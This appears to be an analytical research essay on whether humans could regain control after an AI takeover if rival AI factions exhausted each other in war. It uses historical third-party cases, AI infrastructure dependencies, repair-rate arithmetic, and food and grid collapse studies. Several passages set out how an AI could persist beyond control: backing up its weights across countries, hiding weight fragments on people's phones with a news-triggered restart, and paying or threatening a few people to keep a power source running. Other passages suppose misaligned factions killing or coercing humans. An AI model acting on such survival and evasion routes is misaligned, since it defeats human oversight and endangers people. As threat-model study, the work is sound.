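In the eastern Mediterranean, the winner was an outside power, Rome. When a rebellion crippled Egypt at the end of the third century BC, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire agreed to divide its lands. Egypt and several Greek cities asked Rome for help, and Rome's intervention ended the independent balance of power among the three kingdoms.

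Every winner in these examples had an army that could take on the others. Motin counts a country as a great power only if it has a reasonable prospect of badly weakening the strongest state, even in a war it loses. Humans facing much stronger AI factions would not meet that definition, though an aligned AI might. If one faction collapsed, the surviving faction would probably reach the collapsed faction's data centres before humans did.

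### The last Roman–Persian war and the Arab conquests

The best-known case of a third party gaining from an exhausting war comes from the seventh century. The Byzantine Empire (the surviving eastern part of the Roman Empire) and the Sasanian Empire of Persia had fought on and off for centuries. Their last war followed a coup in 602, in which an officer called Phocas killed the Byzantine emperor Maurice and took his place. Khosrow II of Persia, whom Maurice had once helped regain the Persian throne, used the murder to justify invading.

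Over the next two decades, Persian armies took Syria, Palestine, Egypt and parts of Anatolia. They captured Jerusalem in 614. In 626, they and the Avars, who ruled the lands along the middle Danube, tried and failed to take Constantinople. By then the new Byzantine emperor, Heraclius, was fighting back. He invaded the Persian heartland in 627 with Turkish help and won a major battle at Nineveh. A coup removed Khosrow the next year, and Persia gave back what it had conquered.

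Few wars between great powers have come closer to exhausting both sides than this one. After 26 years of fighting, the borders were roughly where they had started, and each side had more than 200,000 dead. Plague had also weakened both empires, and Persia then fell into four years of civil war.

In Arabia, meanwhile, Muhammad had founded a state at Medina in 622 and gained control of Mecca by 630. He died in 632, and his successor Abu Bakr brought the tribes of the peninsula under one government. Within about two years, Arab armies had entered both empires. They defeated a large Byzantine army at the river Yarmuk in 636, took the Persian capital soon afterwards, and had conquered Egypt by 642. The Sasanian Empire had fallen by 651. Much of the land the Byzantines lost in Syria and Egypt was land they had recovered from Persia only a few years before.

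Most historians count exhaustion among the main reasons for the Arab conquests, but it probably doesn't explain them alone. The historian Fred Donner gives most weight to the new Islamic state, which had a shared ideology and could mobilise people on a large scale. Before that, Arab tribes had spent much of their military strength fighting each other. In *War, Politics, and the Rise of Nations*, Wang (2025) says an early sign of a rising power is that culturally close peoples stop fighting each other and unite, as the Greeks did before they conquered Persia and the Mongols did before they conquered northern China.

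Some of the empires' weakness also came from their own decisions. Both had relied on Arab client kingdoms to guard the desert frontier, and both had removed these kingdoms by the early 600s. Arab tribes defeated a Persian force at Dhi Qar between 604 and 611, when Persia was winning its war against the Byzantines. Many Jews and Christians in the conquered provinces may also have disliked their rulers too much to defend them. Few sources from the period survive, so historians can't weigh these causes precisely.

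Outcomes within the same war also suggest that exhaustion was not enough to guarantee conquest by a third party. The Persian empire fell, but the equally exhausted Byzantines kept most of Anatolia, and their empire lasted another eight centuries. The Avars and the western Turks bordered the same ruined empires as the Arabs, but the Avars lost much of their power after failing to take Constantinople, and the Turks soon had a civil war.

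The Arabs had nearly every advantage a third party could have. Most of Arabia lay outside the war zone. They had their own armies, and many Arabs had fought for the Byzantine or Persian empire. They could also use what they captured, and for decades they kept the old tax offices running with the same officials. Even so, the two former enemies could still cooperate against them. By one account, Byzantine and Persian troops fought side by side at Firaz in about 634, only six years after the empires had made peace.

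### The United States and the former colonies

The United States gained from both world wars, although it fought in both. It stayed out of the first until 1917 and the second until December 1941, selling food and weapons, mostly to the side it later joined. Two oceans kept almost all the fighting away from its factories. By 1945 it was making about half of the world's manufactured goods, while many German, Japanese and Soviet cities were in ruins.

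But the United States had been the world's largest economy since before 1914. It was a strong power that entered late, so its success is poor evidence of a weak power's chances. It is a better comparison for a powerful aligned AI whose machines the warring factions could not reach.

Colonies resemble humans under AI rule more closely, because they started out weak and under someone else's control. Japan drove the Dutch out of Indonesia in 1942. Indonesian leaders declared independence two days after Japan announced its surrender in August 1945. Many of their soldiers had trained in Japanese-organized militias, and the soldiers seized Japanese weapons. The Dutch came back and fought until 1949, when they gave up under American pressure. In India, more than two million people had volunteered for the army that fought under British command. Britain ended the war heavily in debt, partly to India,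 and left in 1947.

People in both colonies suffered terribly before independence. Famine killed around 3 million people in Bengal in 1943, and hunger and forced labour killed very large numbers in Indonesia. Their rulers could also withdraw to their home countries. Britain could give up India and remain rich and secure, but an AI faction that gave up its data centres and power stations might not survive, so it would have much more reason to keep fighting.

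### Third parties that lost

By 1795, Prussia, Austria and Russia had divided Poland among themselves. In the First World War, Germany and Austria-Hungary fought Russia, and by the end all three empires had collapsed. Poland became independent again in November 1918, even though armies had fought across its territory. This may be the best precedent for humans regaining control after a war between AI systems, since a people without a state regained one when all of its rulers fell at nearly the same time. Some of Poland's soldiers had trained under Austrian command, and it needed them to beat back an invasion by Soviet Russia in 1920.

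In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Poland again, and they invaded it the next month. Less than two years later, Germany attacked the Soviet Union, and Poland's two conquerors were fighting the largest land war in history. Humans hoping to regain control this way would need rival AI systems to turn on each other similarly. The Polish underground army, which had more than 300,000 members at its height, planned to seize cities after the Germans weakened but before Soviet troops took control.

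The Polish resistance rose against the Germans in Warsaw in August 1944. Soviet forces halted nearby, for reasons historians still dispute, and the Germans crushed the uprising after 63 days. They killed well over 100,000 civilians and destroyed most of the city. The war killed nearly 6 million Polish citizens, about one in six. Around half were Jews whom the Germans murdered. Soviet-dominated communist governments then ruled Poland until 1989. The resistance was larger than anything Poland had in 1918, but this time one of the country's two conquerors, the Soviet Union, had won the war.

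Hardly any of the fighting took place in Korea, an advantage Poland lacked. When Japan surrendered in 1945 after 35 years of colonial rule, Koreans formed local committees across the country and proclaimed a republic in Seoul in early September. By then Soviet troops had entered the north, and two American officers had picked the 38th parallel, in a single August night, as the line between the Soviet and American zones. The American authorities refused to recognise the new republic.

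A Korean government in exile had a small army in China, but the war ended while some of its men were still training for operations in Korea. The army was too small to take control of the country after Japan's defeat, and Soviet and American forces occupied it within about a month. Two rival Korean states formed in 1948, and the war that began between them in 1950 killed more than 2 million people.

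The Native American nations of the Great Lakes and the Ohio valley lost their bargaining position when Britain defeated France. The two powers had competed for the nations' support with gifts, trade and gunpowder, much as Simmel describes. Before the peace treaty, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back the gifts and restricted sales of gunpowder. In the treaty, signed in 1763, France handed Britain its claims to nearly all the land east of the Mississippi without consulting the people who lived there.

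Several nations went to war that year. Their best-known leader was Pontiac, an Odawa. They captured eight British forts but failed to take the strongest, at Detroit and Pittsburgh. Their resistance won back some of the trade, and Britain forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians. But Britain could not enforce the ban, and by 1783 the new United States was claiming the land. The nations had skilled fighters who knew the country well and could use European guns, but they depended on Europeans for gunpowder and replacement guns.

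A comment in *Why Not Wait on AI Risk* also compares AIs to rival colonial powers. The commenter imagines an island called Atlantis, whose own laws let its people use European technology but forbid them to understand it. Europeans come to work there and gradually take over the economy, until they outnumber the islanders 100 to 1. The commenter expects the islanders to lose control long before then, and thinks humans who rely on AI-designed technology would be in a similar position. The comparison would be weaker after a war that destroyed the newest equipment, because people built today's power stations and data centres and could probably run some of them again.

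### How humans would compare

| Third party | Away from the fighting? | Own forces? | Able to use the belligerents' technology? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabs, 630s | Mostly | Yes, newly united | Yes | Conquered Persia and much of the Byzantine Empire |
| United States, 1914–45 | Almost entirely | Yes | Yes, and made its own | Became the strongest power |
| Indonesia, 1945–49 | No, Japan occupied it | Some | Yes, including captured weapons | Independence after four more years of war |
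| India, 1939–47 | Mostly | Yes, but under British command | Yes | Independence |
| Poland, 1914–18 | No | Some | Yes | Independence |
| Poland, 1939–45 | No | Underground army | Yes, but had few heavy weapons | Soviet domination |
| Korea, 1945 | Mostly | Very few | Partly, since Japanese managers ran much of industry | Division into two states |
| Native American nations, after 1763 | Partly | Yes | Could use guns but not supply themselves | Some concessions, then loss of their land |

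None of the three features separates the third parties that gained from those that failed. Korea was mostly away from the fighting and failed, while Poland was in the middle of it in 1918 and succeeded. The clearest difference is whether a strong power was able and willing to take over when the war ended. One was in all three failures: Britain in 1763, the Soviet Union in Poland, and the Soviet Union and the United States in Korea. Eight hand-picked cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that even well-prepared humans would need all the AI factions to be badly weakened to regain control.

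Humans would be worse placed than most of these third parties. They could not stay away from the fighting, because data centres and power stations are near towns and often share an electricity grid with them. Humans have armies today, but might lose them before the war if AI systems took control of weapons or communications. They would also have to unite quickly, as the Arabs did, which would be hard with nearly 200 countries.

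Humans might do better on technology. They could learn to use captured machines if these were similar enough to machines humans had built. An aligned AI could help with this and might be able to run on the factions' hardware. But it would need data centres too, and the factions would have strong reasons to attack them.

Arab soldiers were as intelligent as Byzantine or Persian ones, and Polish and Indonesian soldiers were as intelligent as those who had occupied their countries. Once the stronger side had lost its wealth and organisation, the contest was between people of equal ability. A damaged AI faction, however, might still plan much better and faster than the humans facing it. It might also recover sooner than Persia, which was still in disorder when the Arabs arrived about six years after the war.

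Third parties also seem to gain more often than they do, because people remember the ones that succeeded. Suppose 100 weak third parties lived through wars between stronger neighbours, and only 5 gained. If history books mention 80 percent of the successes but only 5 percent of the failures, a reader will find 4 successes and about 5 failures, which suggests a success rate of almost one half when the true rate was one in twenty. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have counted the real cases. But accounts of the seventh century do dwell on the Arabs much more than on the Avars, who tried to profit from the same war and failed.

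## What a war would cost the AI systems

A war between AI factions would help humans regain control only if it weakened the factions enough. In the hypothetical case where the factions start with 20 times the human capacity, they would have to lose more than 95 percent of theirs before humans had more. Whether a war could destroy that much depends on what the factions run on, how fast they could replace it, and whether they would still need people to do so.

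### Five things an AI needs

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things that an advanced AI outside human control depends on: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. The list is meant to help governments stop such an AI by cutting off its supplies. An AI faction at war would have similar targets on the other side.

Gruetzemacher thinks an AI needs all five to operate around the world, but can survive in one town or region with only some of them. Worldwide, the scarcest one limits what the AI can do. A faction that keeps 60 percent of its data centres but 10 percent of its electricity can use only about 10 percent of its computing power, so its enemy doesn't have to destroy everything. To run all its surviving data centres again, the faction would only have to restore its electricity to 60 percent.

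Data centres are easy to find because they are very large, use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. They are also clustered, with about 13 percent of the world's capacity in Northern Virginia alone in 2024. A big one usually takes more than a year to build, although xAI got 100,000 chips running in about four months in 2024 by fitting out an empty factory in Memphis.

Production is even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it has recently shipped only about 40 to 55 a year. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around nine tenths of the most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. It broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Chip factories are also delicate. After a fire damaged a small part of a Renesas chip plant in Japan in March 2021, the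 plant took about three months to return to full output.

But the chips already in use would keep working after the chip factories were destroyed. If 10 percent of a faction's remaining chips failed each year and it couldn't make more, it would still have half its original stock after six and a half years, far longer than most wars last. Losing the factories would hurt the faction mainly because it couldn't replace the chips in a data centre that its enemy had wrecked.

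A data centre stops almost at once without electricity. If the grid fails, batteries cover the first few minutes and diesel generators perhaps a day or two, unless someone delivers more fuel. The hardest parts of a grid to replace are the large transformers that change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities. Manufacturers build them to order, and according to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*, American buyers in the second quarter of 2025 waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 143 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. In May 2026, pv magazine reported waits of up to four years for the largest units. Power Magazine cites an estimate that the United States was 30 percent short of the power transformers it needed in 2025.

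These waits are mostly time spent in a queue, so a faction that controlled a transformer factory could shorten them by putting its own orders first. It could also take transformers from towns it didn't care about, or avoid much of the grid by running gas turbines next to its data centres, as some companies already do. The current waits would be a better guide to the faction's delays if the war also damaged the transformer factories, which already have very little spare capacity.

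Networks are probably the hardest of the five to destroy completely. Gruetzemacher cites earlier work that found that a total shutdown of the global internet would be particularly difficult. Nearly all data between continents travels through a few hundred undersea cables, and ships already repair well over a hundred faults a year. Cutting enough cables would split a faction into pieces that could not coordinate with each other, but each piece would keep whatever chips and power it had.

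The AIs have hardly any robots that could stand in for people. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, but most of these stay in one place and repeat a narrow task. Companies make humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, and those aren't very useful yet. For now, people do the work that robots would have to do in the other four areas, such as fixing the cables, running the chip machines and keeping the power stations going.

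### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

Data centres have already come under attack in one war. In early March 2026, at the start of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud-computing company. Fortune (2026) reports that drones struck two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and that another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged structures and cut off power, and the water used to put out fires did further damage.

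Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time, so the usual backup plans failed. Amazon warned within days that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

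That turned out to be right. Six months later, Amazon gave up on recovering data held only in one of the Emirati zones or only in Bahrain, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The company was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the company had designed its services to survive.

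A few drones, which are cheap by military standards, put some data centres out of use for more than half a year. This supports the idea that a war between AI factions could quickly destroy a lot of computing power. But most of Amazon's customers were running again in other regions, using backups or data they had managed to copy out. They permanently lost only what they had kept in one place, and an AI faction preparing for war would be unlikely to keep its data that way.

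Six months is an uncertain guide to repair times. Amazon had little reason to hurry, since it could serve customers from elsewhere and would have been rebuilding in a war zone. It planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. A faction fighting for its survival would try harder. But the factories that make Amazon's chips and transformers were far from the fighting, and a faction's repairs could take longer if its suppliers' factories were not.

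### What survives as a copy

A war can use up a faction's chips, power stations and factories, but it can't use up the AI itself in the same way, because the AI is a file. The file holds the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and contain everything the model has learned. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A faction could store thousands of copies in different countries for much less than the price of one data centre.

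In a more elaborate version described by Gruetzemacher, an AI could break its weights into pieces and hide them on many people's phones and computers, along with a small program that follows the news. When the reports suggest that the danger has passed, the program would restart the AI across those devices. The AI would run very slowly because the devices would have to exchange data over ordinary connections. Gruetzemacher describes an AI hiding from human authorities, but the method would work against a rival faction too.

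An AI faction that loses 95 percent of its chips can run fewer copies and gets less done, but each copy is as capable as before, as long as enough chips are left to run the full model. A company that loses 95 percent of its staff, by contrast, also loses much of what it knew how to do.

Chip designs and factory software are also easy to copy, but practical know-how is harder. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks stay behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things they have never written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

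Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems to do those jobs because automating them would be profitable, and the systems will pick up the know-how as they learn. Cotra adds that a very capable AI might also work it out from textbooks and by trial and error. If either is right, an AI will be able to store on a drive the knowledge that war can now destroy by killing or scattering a few thousand people.

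### German industry under bombing

The Allied bombing of Germany is the best-documented attempt to wear down an industrial economy from the air. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) sent teams into Germany behind the advancing armies to inspect factories, seize records and question officials. Its findings suggest that bombing does not exhaust an enemy's industry quickly.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that attacks on Germany's ball-bearing industry had any measurable effect on essential war production. The industry had looked like an ideal target because nearly every military machine needed bearings, and about half of Germany's came from around one town, Schweinfurt. A raid in August 1943 cut output there to 35 percent of its earlier level by September. But the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October and did not return for four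 months. The Germans used the time to spread production over more sites, draw on their stocks and redesign equipment to use other kinds of bearing.

Aircraft factories recovered even faster. In one week of February 1944 the Allies dropped over 3,600 tons of bombs on them, and they soon hit every aircraft plant they knew of. In the next two months Germany split 27 plants among 329 sites, according to Gilbert's 1946 article on the campaign in a Caltech magazine. Some of the new workshops were wooden sheds in the woods beside motorways, and the Allies never bombed any of them. Output of single-engine fighters rose by 30 percent in March and had tripled by September.

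Dispersal left too few good supervisors for each site, made the work difficult to inspect, and meant that parts had to travel over a strained transport system. Within a few months, managers were asking for underground factories where they could bring production back together. Many of those had poor ventilation or corroded the machines, and all still relied on electricity and deliveries from outside. Data centres might also move underground. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering burying theirs. A buried data centre is harder to hit, but it still needs a power line and some way to get rid of its heat.

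Oil was the exception. By 1944 Germany made most of its aviation fuel in a small number of huge synthetic plants, which were too complex to break up and scatter. Repeated Allied attacks cut the plants' output from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September, and their output of aviation fuel fell by 97 percent. Tanks and aircraft stood idle for lack of fuel. The damage spread to other industries, because the same plants supplied much of the nitrogen for explosives and the hydrogen for synthetic rubber.

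The Allies had to keep bombing Germany's oil plants in World War II because as many as 350,000 people worked on repairing, rebuilding and dispersing them. At Leuna, the largest plant, several thousand workers partly restored production about ten days after the first raid. The Allies had to attack Leuna 22 times with more than 18,000 tons of bombs, and its production still averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war.

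AI factions would easily find targets equivalent to the German oil plants, because advanced chip factories and the plants that make lithography machines are just as few and just as hard to disperse. But chips last for years, whereas Germany burned its fuel every day and ran short within six months. To hurt a rival as quickly, a faction would have to attack its electricity supply. Gilbert thinks the Allies could have paralysed German industry this way. Allied intelligence had wrongly assumed that the German grid could easily make up for the loss of a few power stations.

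Weapons are also much more accurate now. The Survey found that only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, whereas a modern drone can target a single building. German machine tools often survived when the factory around them collapsed, but servers are unlikely to withstand fire and water as well. Germany also had a great deal of spare capacity, because many of its factories worked a single shift until late in the war and could make up for losses by working longer hours. AI companies already use nearly all the chips they can get. A faction could free up some capacity by dropping everything that didn't help it fight, but probably less than Germany had.

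### How repair limits the damage

A simple calculation shows how hard it is to push losses past 95 percent while the other side keeps repairing. Let *d* be the share of working capacity that attacks destroy each month, and *r* the share of broken capacity that repairs restore. If both rates stay the same, the share still working settles at

*r* / (*d* + *r*).

Suppose two equal factions each destroy a fifth of the other's working capacity every month. Without repairs, both would be below half strength after four months and below 5 percent after fourteen. If each can repair just 5 percent of its broken capacity a month, both level off at 20 percent of full strength for the rest of the war. To hold a faction at 5 percent, its enemy has to destroy a share of its working capacity each month that is 19 times the share of its broken capacity that it repairs. Leuna's average of 9 percent corresponds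 to a ratio of about ten to one.

The Allies managed that ratio with growing air forces and American factories that nobody could bomb. Two factions wearing each other out don't have that advantage. Their attacks weaken as they lose capacity, and the last few targets are likely to be small, well-hidden ones. The calculation assumes that attacks weaken no faster than the number of targets shrinks, so it may well overestimate how much the attackers could destroy.

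It also wrongly treats all capacity as equally easy to repair. Workers can patch up a building or a power line in days or weeks, but nobody can repair a burnt-out chip, and replacing it takes a working chip factory. If the war destroyed those factories early, the repair rate for compute could fall close to zero even while everything around it recovered. The hope for very deep losses therefore depends less on how hard the factions hit each other's data centres than on whether they destroy the means of replacing them, which currently include millions of people.

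### When machines no longer need people

A war between AI systems that still depended on humans would be very different from a war between self-sufficient ones. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AIs would reach the milestone of self-sufficiency when they could go on copying themselves indefinitely even if every human dropped dead. They would have to keep repairing their power supply and buildings to avoid shutting down, and to grow they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

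AI systems would need more than intelligence to survive without people. If people still do the repairs at power stations, an AI that could run repair robots might still be in trouble without those people, because the robots wouldn't be there. Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years, and that it more likely than not will within ten.

Lee disagreed in a June 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Lee puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within twenty years at under 10 percent, gives fifty years as a middle estimate, and allows a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. The main reason is that things in the physical world keep taking longer than people expect. Six years earlier, Lee had written about small robots that delivered lunches around a university campus. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't.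 Humanoid robots are much harder to make. Their hands can't match human ones, and a robot can't replace a worker if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow.

Cotra suspects that the robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly, and the main constraint would then be how fast factories could build them. Cotra also takes seriously a route without humanoids, in which a very advanced AI directs laboratory work and develops tiny, partly biological machines that build copies of themselves. Lee doubts that this technology would arrive quickly.

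It is hard to choose between these forecasts because settling the matter would take evidence about robots and factories, and progress in software is only an indirect guide to those. Giving the two forecasts equal weight yields roughly 30 percent within ten years, which leaves a good chance of either kind of war.

Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agrees. They disagree about how far that number could fall before it reaches zero. Cotra can imagine a few thousand people filling the gaps left by millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If an AI needs something from a mine in Chile, and a robot can do 99 percent of the work there, somebody still has to be at the mine to do the rest. But Lee does expect a stage, a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, when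 AI could run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions.

If war came before the AI systems were self-sufficient, killing or displacing workers would also deprive the systems of labour they need. Data centres might survive the fighting but lose power because nobody came to repair the substation. Factions that understood this would have a strong reason to keep certain workers alive and an equally strong reason to deny them to the other side. Engineers at chip factories and power stations could become some of the most valuable targets in the war.

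In the repair calculation, the factions level off at 20 percent of capacity if a fifth of working capacity is destroyed each month and 5 percent of broken capacity is repaired. If the loss of workers cut repairs to 1 percent a month, the factions would level off just below 5 percent. That is low enough for humans to come out ahead in the invented case, but only if humans had lost nothing, and the missing workers are human losses too. If the same events halved human capacity, the factions would have to fall below 2.5 percent, which would require repairs to drop to about half a percent a month.

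Once AI systems are self-sufficient, their machines can keep running even if human workers die, and robots that can build power stations can rebuild them. The shift to self-sufficiency would probably be gradual. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the earliest point at which machines can produce anything in some industry without people, however slowly. Today, every major industry would still produce nothing without humans. A faction that had only just reached adequacy would survive the loss of its workers, but a war could set it back a long way.

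An AI system also needs far fewer resources to survive than to grow. With cooling included, 10,000 advanced chips use about 20 megawatts, which a small hydroelectric station can supply with a handful of staff. If one copy of a model needs 32 chips, the 10,000 could run about 300 copies. A surviving system of this size would need a dam, some spare parts and a few people it could pay or threaten, but it would not need tens of millions of people, and it could go years without a chip factory.

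## What the same war would cost humans

People need a steady supply of food, whereas a damaged AI system could wait years for a new chip factory. In the hypothetical case where the AI factions start with 20 times the human capacity and humans keep 60 percent of theirs, the factions would have to fall below 3 percent of their starting capacity for humans to have more. According to the opposing view, a war destructive enough to weaken the factions that much would ruin humans first.

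### Why a faction at war might stop sparing people

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano names war between AIs as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He guesses that in peacetime, an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. Keeping Earth fit for humans might slow its growth by a month, which hardly matters to something that expects to spread through space for millions of years. An AI would lose so little by sparing people that even a faint preference for having them around could be enough to save them.

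War between AIs makes humans worse off, because even a short delay can decide which AI gets most of the resources. A faction that would have left some rivers and farmland alone in peacetime may now use everything it can reach, and heat or poison the rest, because its rival is doing the same.

Suppose two equal factions have industries that double in size every three months, and one accepts a month's delay to keep its territory habitable. Its rival would then have 26 percent more capacity when they fight. Under Lanchester's square law, the rival would destroy the smaller side and still have about 60 percent of its own forces. A two-day delay would give the rival an edge of only 1.5 percent. The rival would still win under the same law, with about 17 percent of its forces left, but in a real war luck would outweigh such a small edge. Luck would be much less likely to outweigh the edge from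 a month's delay.

The factions could agree to spare the human habitat, so that neither fell behind the other by doing so. Cheating might be fairly easy to detect, since a new town-sized power station is visible from orbit. But factions that could hold to such an agreement could probably have avoided the war.

Christiano also thinks weak AI systems are more dangerous to people than very strong ones. A very strong AI could make itself safe from humanity using a tiny fraction of its resources. A weak one might threaten people to make them back down and then have to carry out the threat, or it might be unable to ensure people were harmless without killing them. Human recovery depends on the war turning strong factions into weak ones, which on this view would make them more dangerous to people.

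Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at around 50 percent, and objects both to people who say 99 percent and to arguments that would justify only 1 percent. Another commenter in the same discussion gave a misaligned takeover a 50 percent chance of killing more than 99 percent of people, with everyone dying in two thirds of those cases. That commenter later decided both outcomes were notably less likely. These are guesses about takeovers in general, and if Christiano's mechanism is right, the figures should be higher for a takeover that led to war.

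Christiano's earlier essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) lists reasons an aligned AI might be unable to copy what a misaligned one does. One is "human fragility". An AI that cares only about making paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, but an AI that wants its humans alive can't make the same threat back. Christiano adds that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which could be a greater or smaller liability than human dependence on ecosystems, but he doesn't say which he expects.

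An aligned AI has both weaknesses. It needs data centres, as every faction does, and it also needs living people, partly so that they can work out what they want and tell it. If its goal is whatever a certain group of humans wants, an enemy can attack it by killing the group or, as Christiano also warns, by changing their minds. People could protect themselves from manipulation by talking to hardly anyone, but a society trying to organise its own recovery can't do that.

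### Eight billion people without electricity

An optimist might respond to concerns about human fragility by arguing that humanity would survive a simultaneous loss of all power and the AIs would stop, because people have lived without electricity before and no AI can run without it.

This is right as a claim about the species, but it is much less comforting for the people now alive. In 1800 the world had about a billion people, and fewer than one in ten lived in a town or city. It now has more than eight billion, and over half are urban. Their water mostly comes through electric pumps, and their food comes by truck from farms that run on diesel and factory-made fertiliser. Around nine million people have type 1 diabetes and would die within weeks without insulin.

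Experts disagree about how many people would die if a whole country permanently lost its electrical grid. The best-known figure comes from a 2008 hearing in the US Congress. Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman, had read an advance copy of a novel in which an electromagnetic pulse destroys the American grid and about nine in ten people die within a year. He asked William Graham, who chaired a federal commission on such attacks, whether that was realistic, and Graham replied that it was in the correct range. Graham thought a mostly rural economy could support about 30 million people, roughly a tenth of the population.

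The figure rests almost entirely on the fact that the United States had about 30 million people in 1860. That comparison leaves out modern seeds and the great expansion of farmland since then. It also leaves out that Americans in 1860 had horses and knew how to plough with them.

Measured cases are far milder. Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some customers waited almost a year for power. Researchers later attributed about 3,000 deaths over the first six months to the storm and its aftermath, or roughly one resident in 1,100. But ships and aircraft were bringing food, fuel and repair crews the whole time, so Puerto Rico gives a fair idea only of losing a grid while the rest of the world still works. The 2008 figure is a guess about a general collapse, with no working region left to send help.

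### What farms could still grow

Food is the largest part of the difference between those two. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how harvests would change if the whole world lost its electricity and, with it, most of its industry.

Researchers divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 kilometres across and modelled the yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57 percent of the calories in human diets. Their statistical model multiplies the yield by a factor for each farming input, after allowing for climate and soil. They fitted it to 80 percent of the data, checked it against the rest, and then used it to estimate yields as inputs were lost. In the first year of the scenario, electric irrigation pumps stop and farmers have only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, but tractors keep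 running on stored fuel. From the second year, there is no fuel or factory-made fertiliser, and cattle pull the ploughs.

Crop yields fall by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, depending on the crop, and by 35 to 48 percent from the second year on. Losses are largest where farming is most industrial. In that later period, North America and Oceania lose almost 48 percent and parts of Central Europe up to 75 percent, while Africa loses about 26 percent on average.

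Losing nearly half the harvest would not necessarily starve half the population, because people directly eat only a little over half of the calories in the world's crops. Animals eat about a third, and much of the remainder becomes fuel. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* proposes giving people the crops that now go to animals and biofuel plants, wasting less, planting many more beans and other legumes to put nitrogen back in the soil, and burning wood from landfills for energy and for the potassium and phosphorus in it. It concludes that farms could feed everyone with these measures. A companion paper, Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), concludes that nearly everyone could also have water, sanitation, shelter and medicine, at least in the short and medium term.

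The three papers show that it is physically possible for enough food to exist, but they don't establish whether it would reach anyone. They also share some authors, so they are not really independent.

The yield estimates may be too optimistic. Moersdorf and colleagues had no worldwide data on seeds, farmers' knowledge or the movement of refugees, and they expect most of what they left out to make things worse. Most corn, for example, grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy each year. Earlier work, which assumed a return to pre-industrial yields, put the loss at 60 percent. In the model, rice yields rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides, probably because of a flaw in the data. The model also assumes that some transport still carries supplies to farms and food to towns.

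A war between AI factions would do the most direct harm by taking fuel that farmers need. The estimate for the first year relies on about 147 million tonnes of stored diesel. Farming uses 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so the stocks are enough if farmers get most of them. But data centres that have lost grid power run on diesel generators, and many military vehicles also burn diesel. If the factions seized more than a quarter of the stocks, there wouldn't be enough left for a full year of farming, and people would have less time to prepare for the change to draught animals. World food reserves usually last only four to seven months.

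The people most likely to have food after such a war are those who farm with few bought supplies, and most of them live far from the chip factories and big data centres that humans would need to take over.

### Ukraine's grid under attack

Both of those cases involve a single blow. In Ukraine, an enemy has attacked the grid for years while people have kept repairing it.

Russia began mass missile and drone strikes on Ukrainian power stations and substations in October 2022. On 23 November, strikes cut all the country's nuclear power stations off from the grid, and most Ukrainians lost power. Engineers restored it to hospitals and waterworks within about a day. In the spring of 2024, Russia knocked out around 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half the previous winter's peak demand. That summer, many households had no electricity for much of the day. One attack in January 2026 left about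 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv, nearly half the city's total, without heat in freezing weather.

Ukraine kept working anyway. Railways brought out diesel locomotives, shops ran on generators, and farmers kept exporting tens of millions of tonnes of grain a year. The economy shrank by 29 percent in 2022, mostly because of the invasion as a whole, and started growing again the following year. If human society held together as well as Ukraine has, a war between AI factions would barely reduce the hope of regaining control. If humans lost 29 percent of their capacity, the factions in the 20-to-1 case would have to lose about 96.5 percent of theirs, compared with 95 percent if humans lost nothing.

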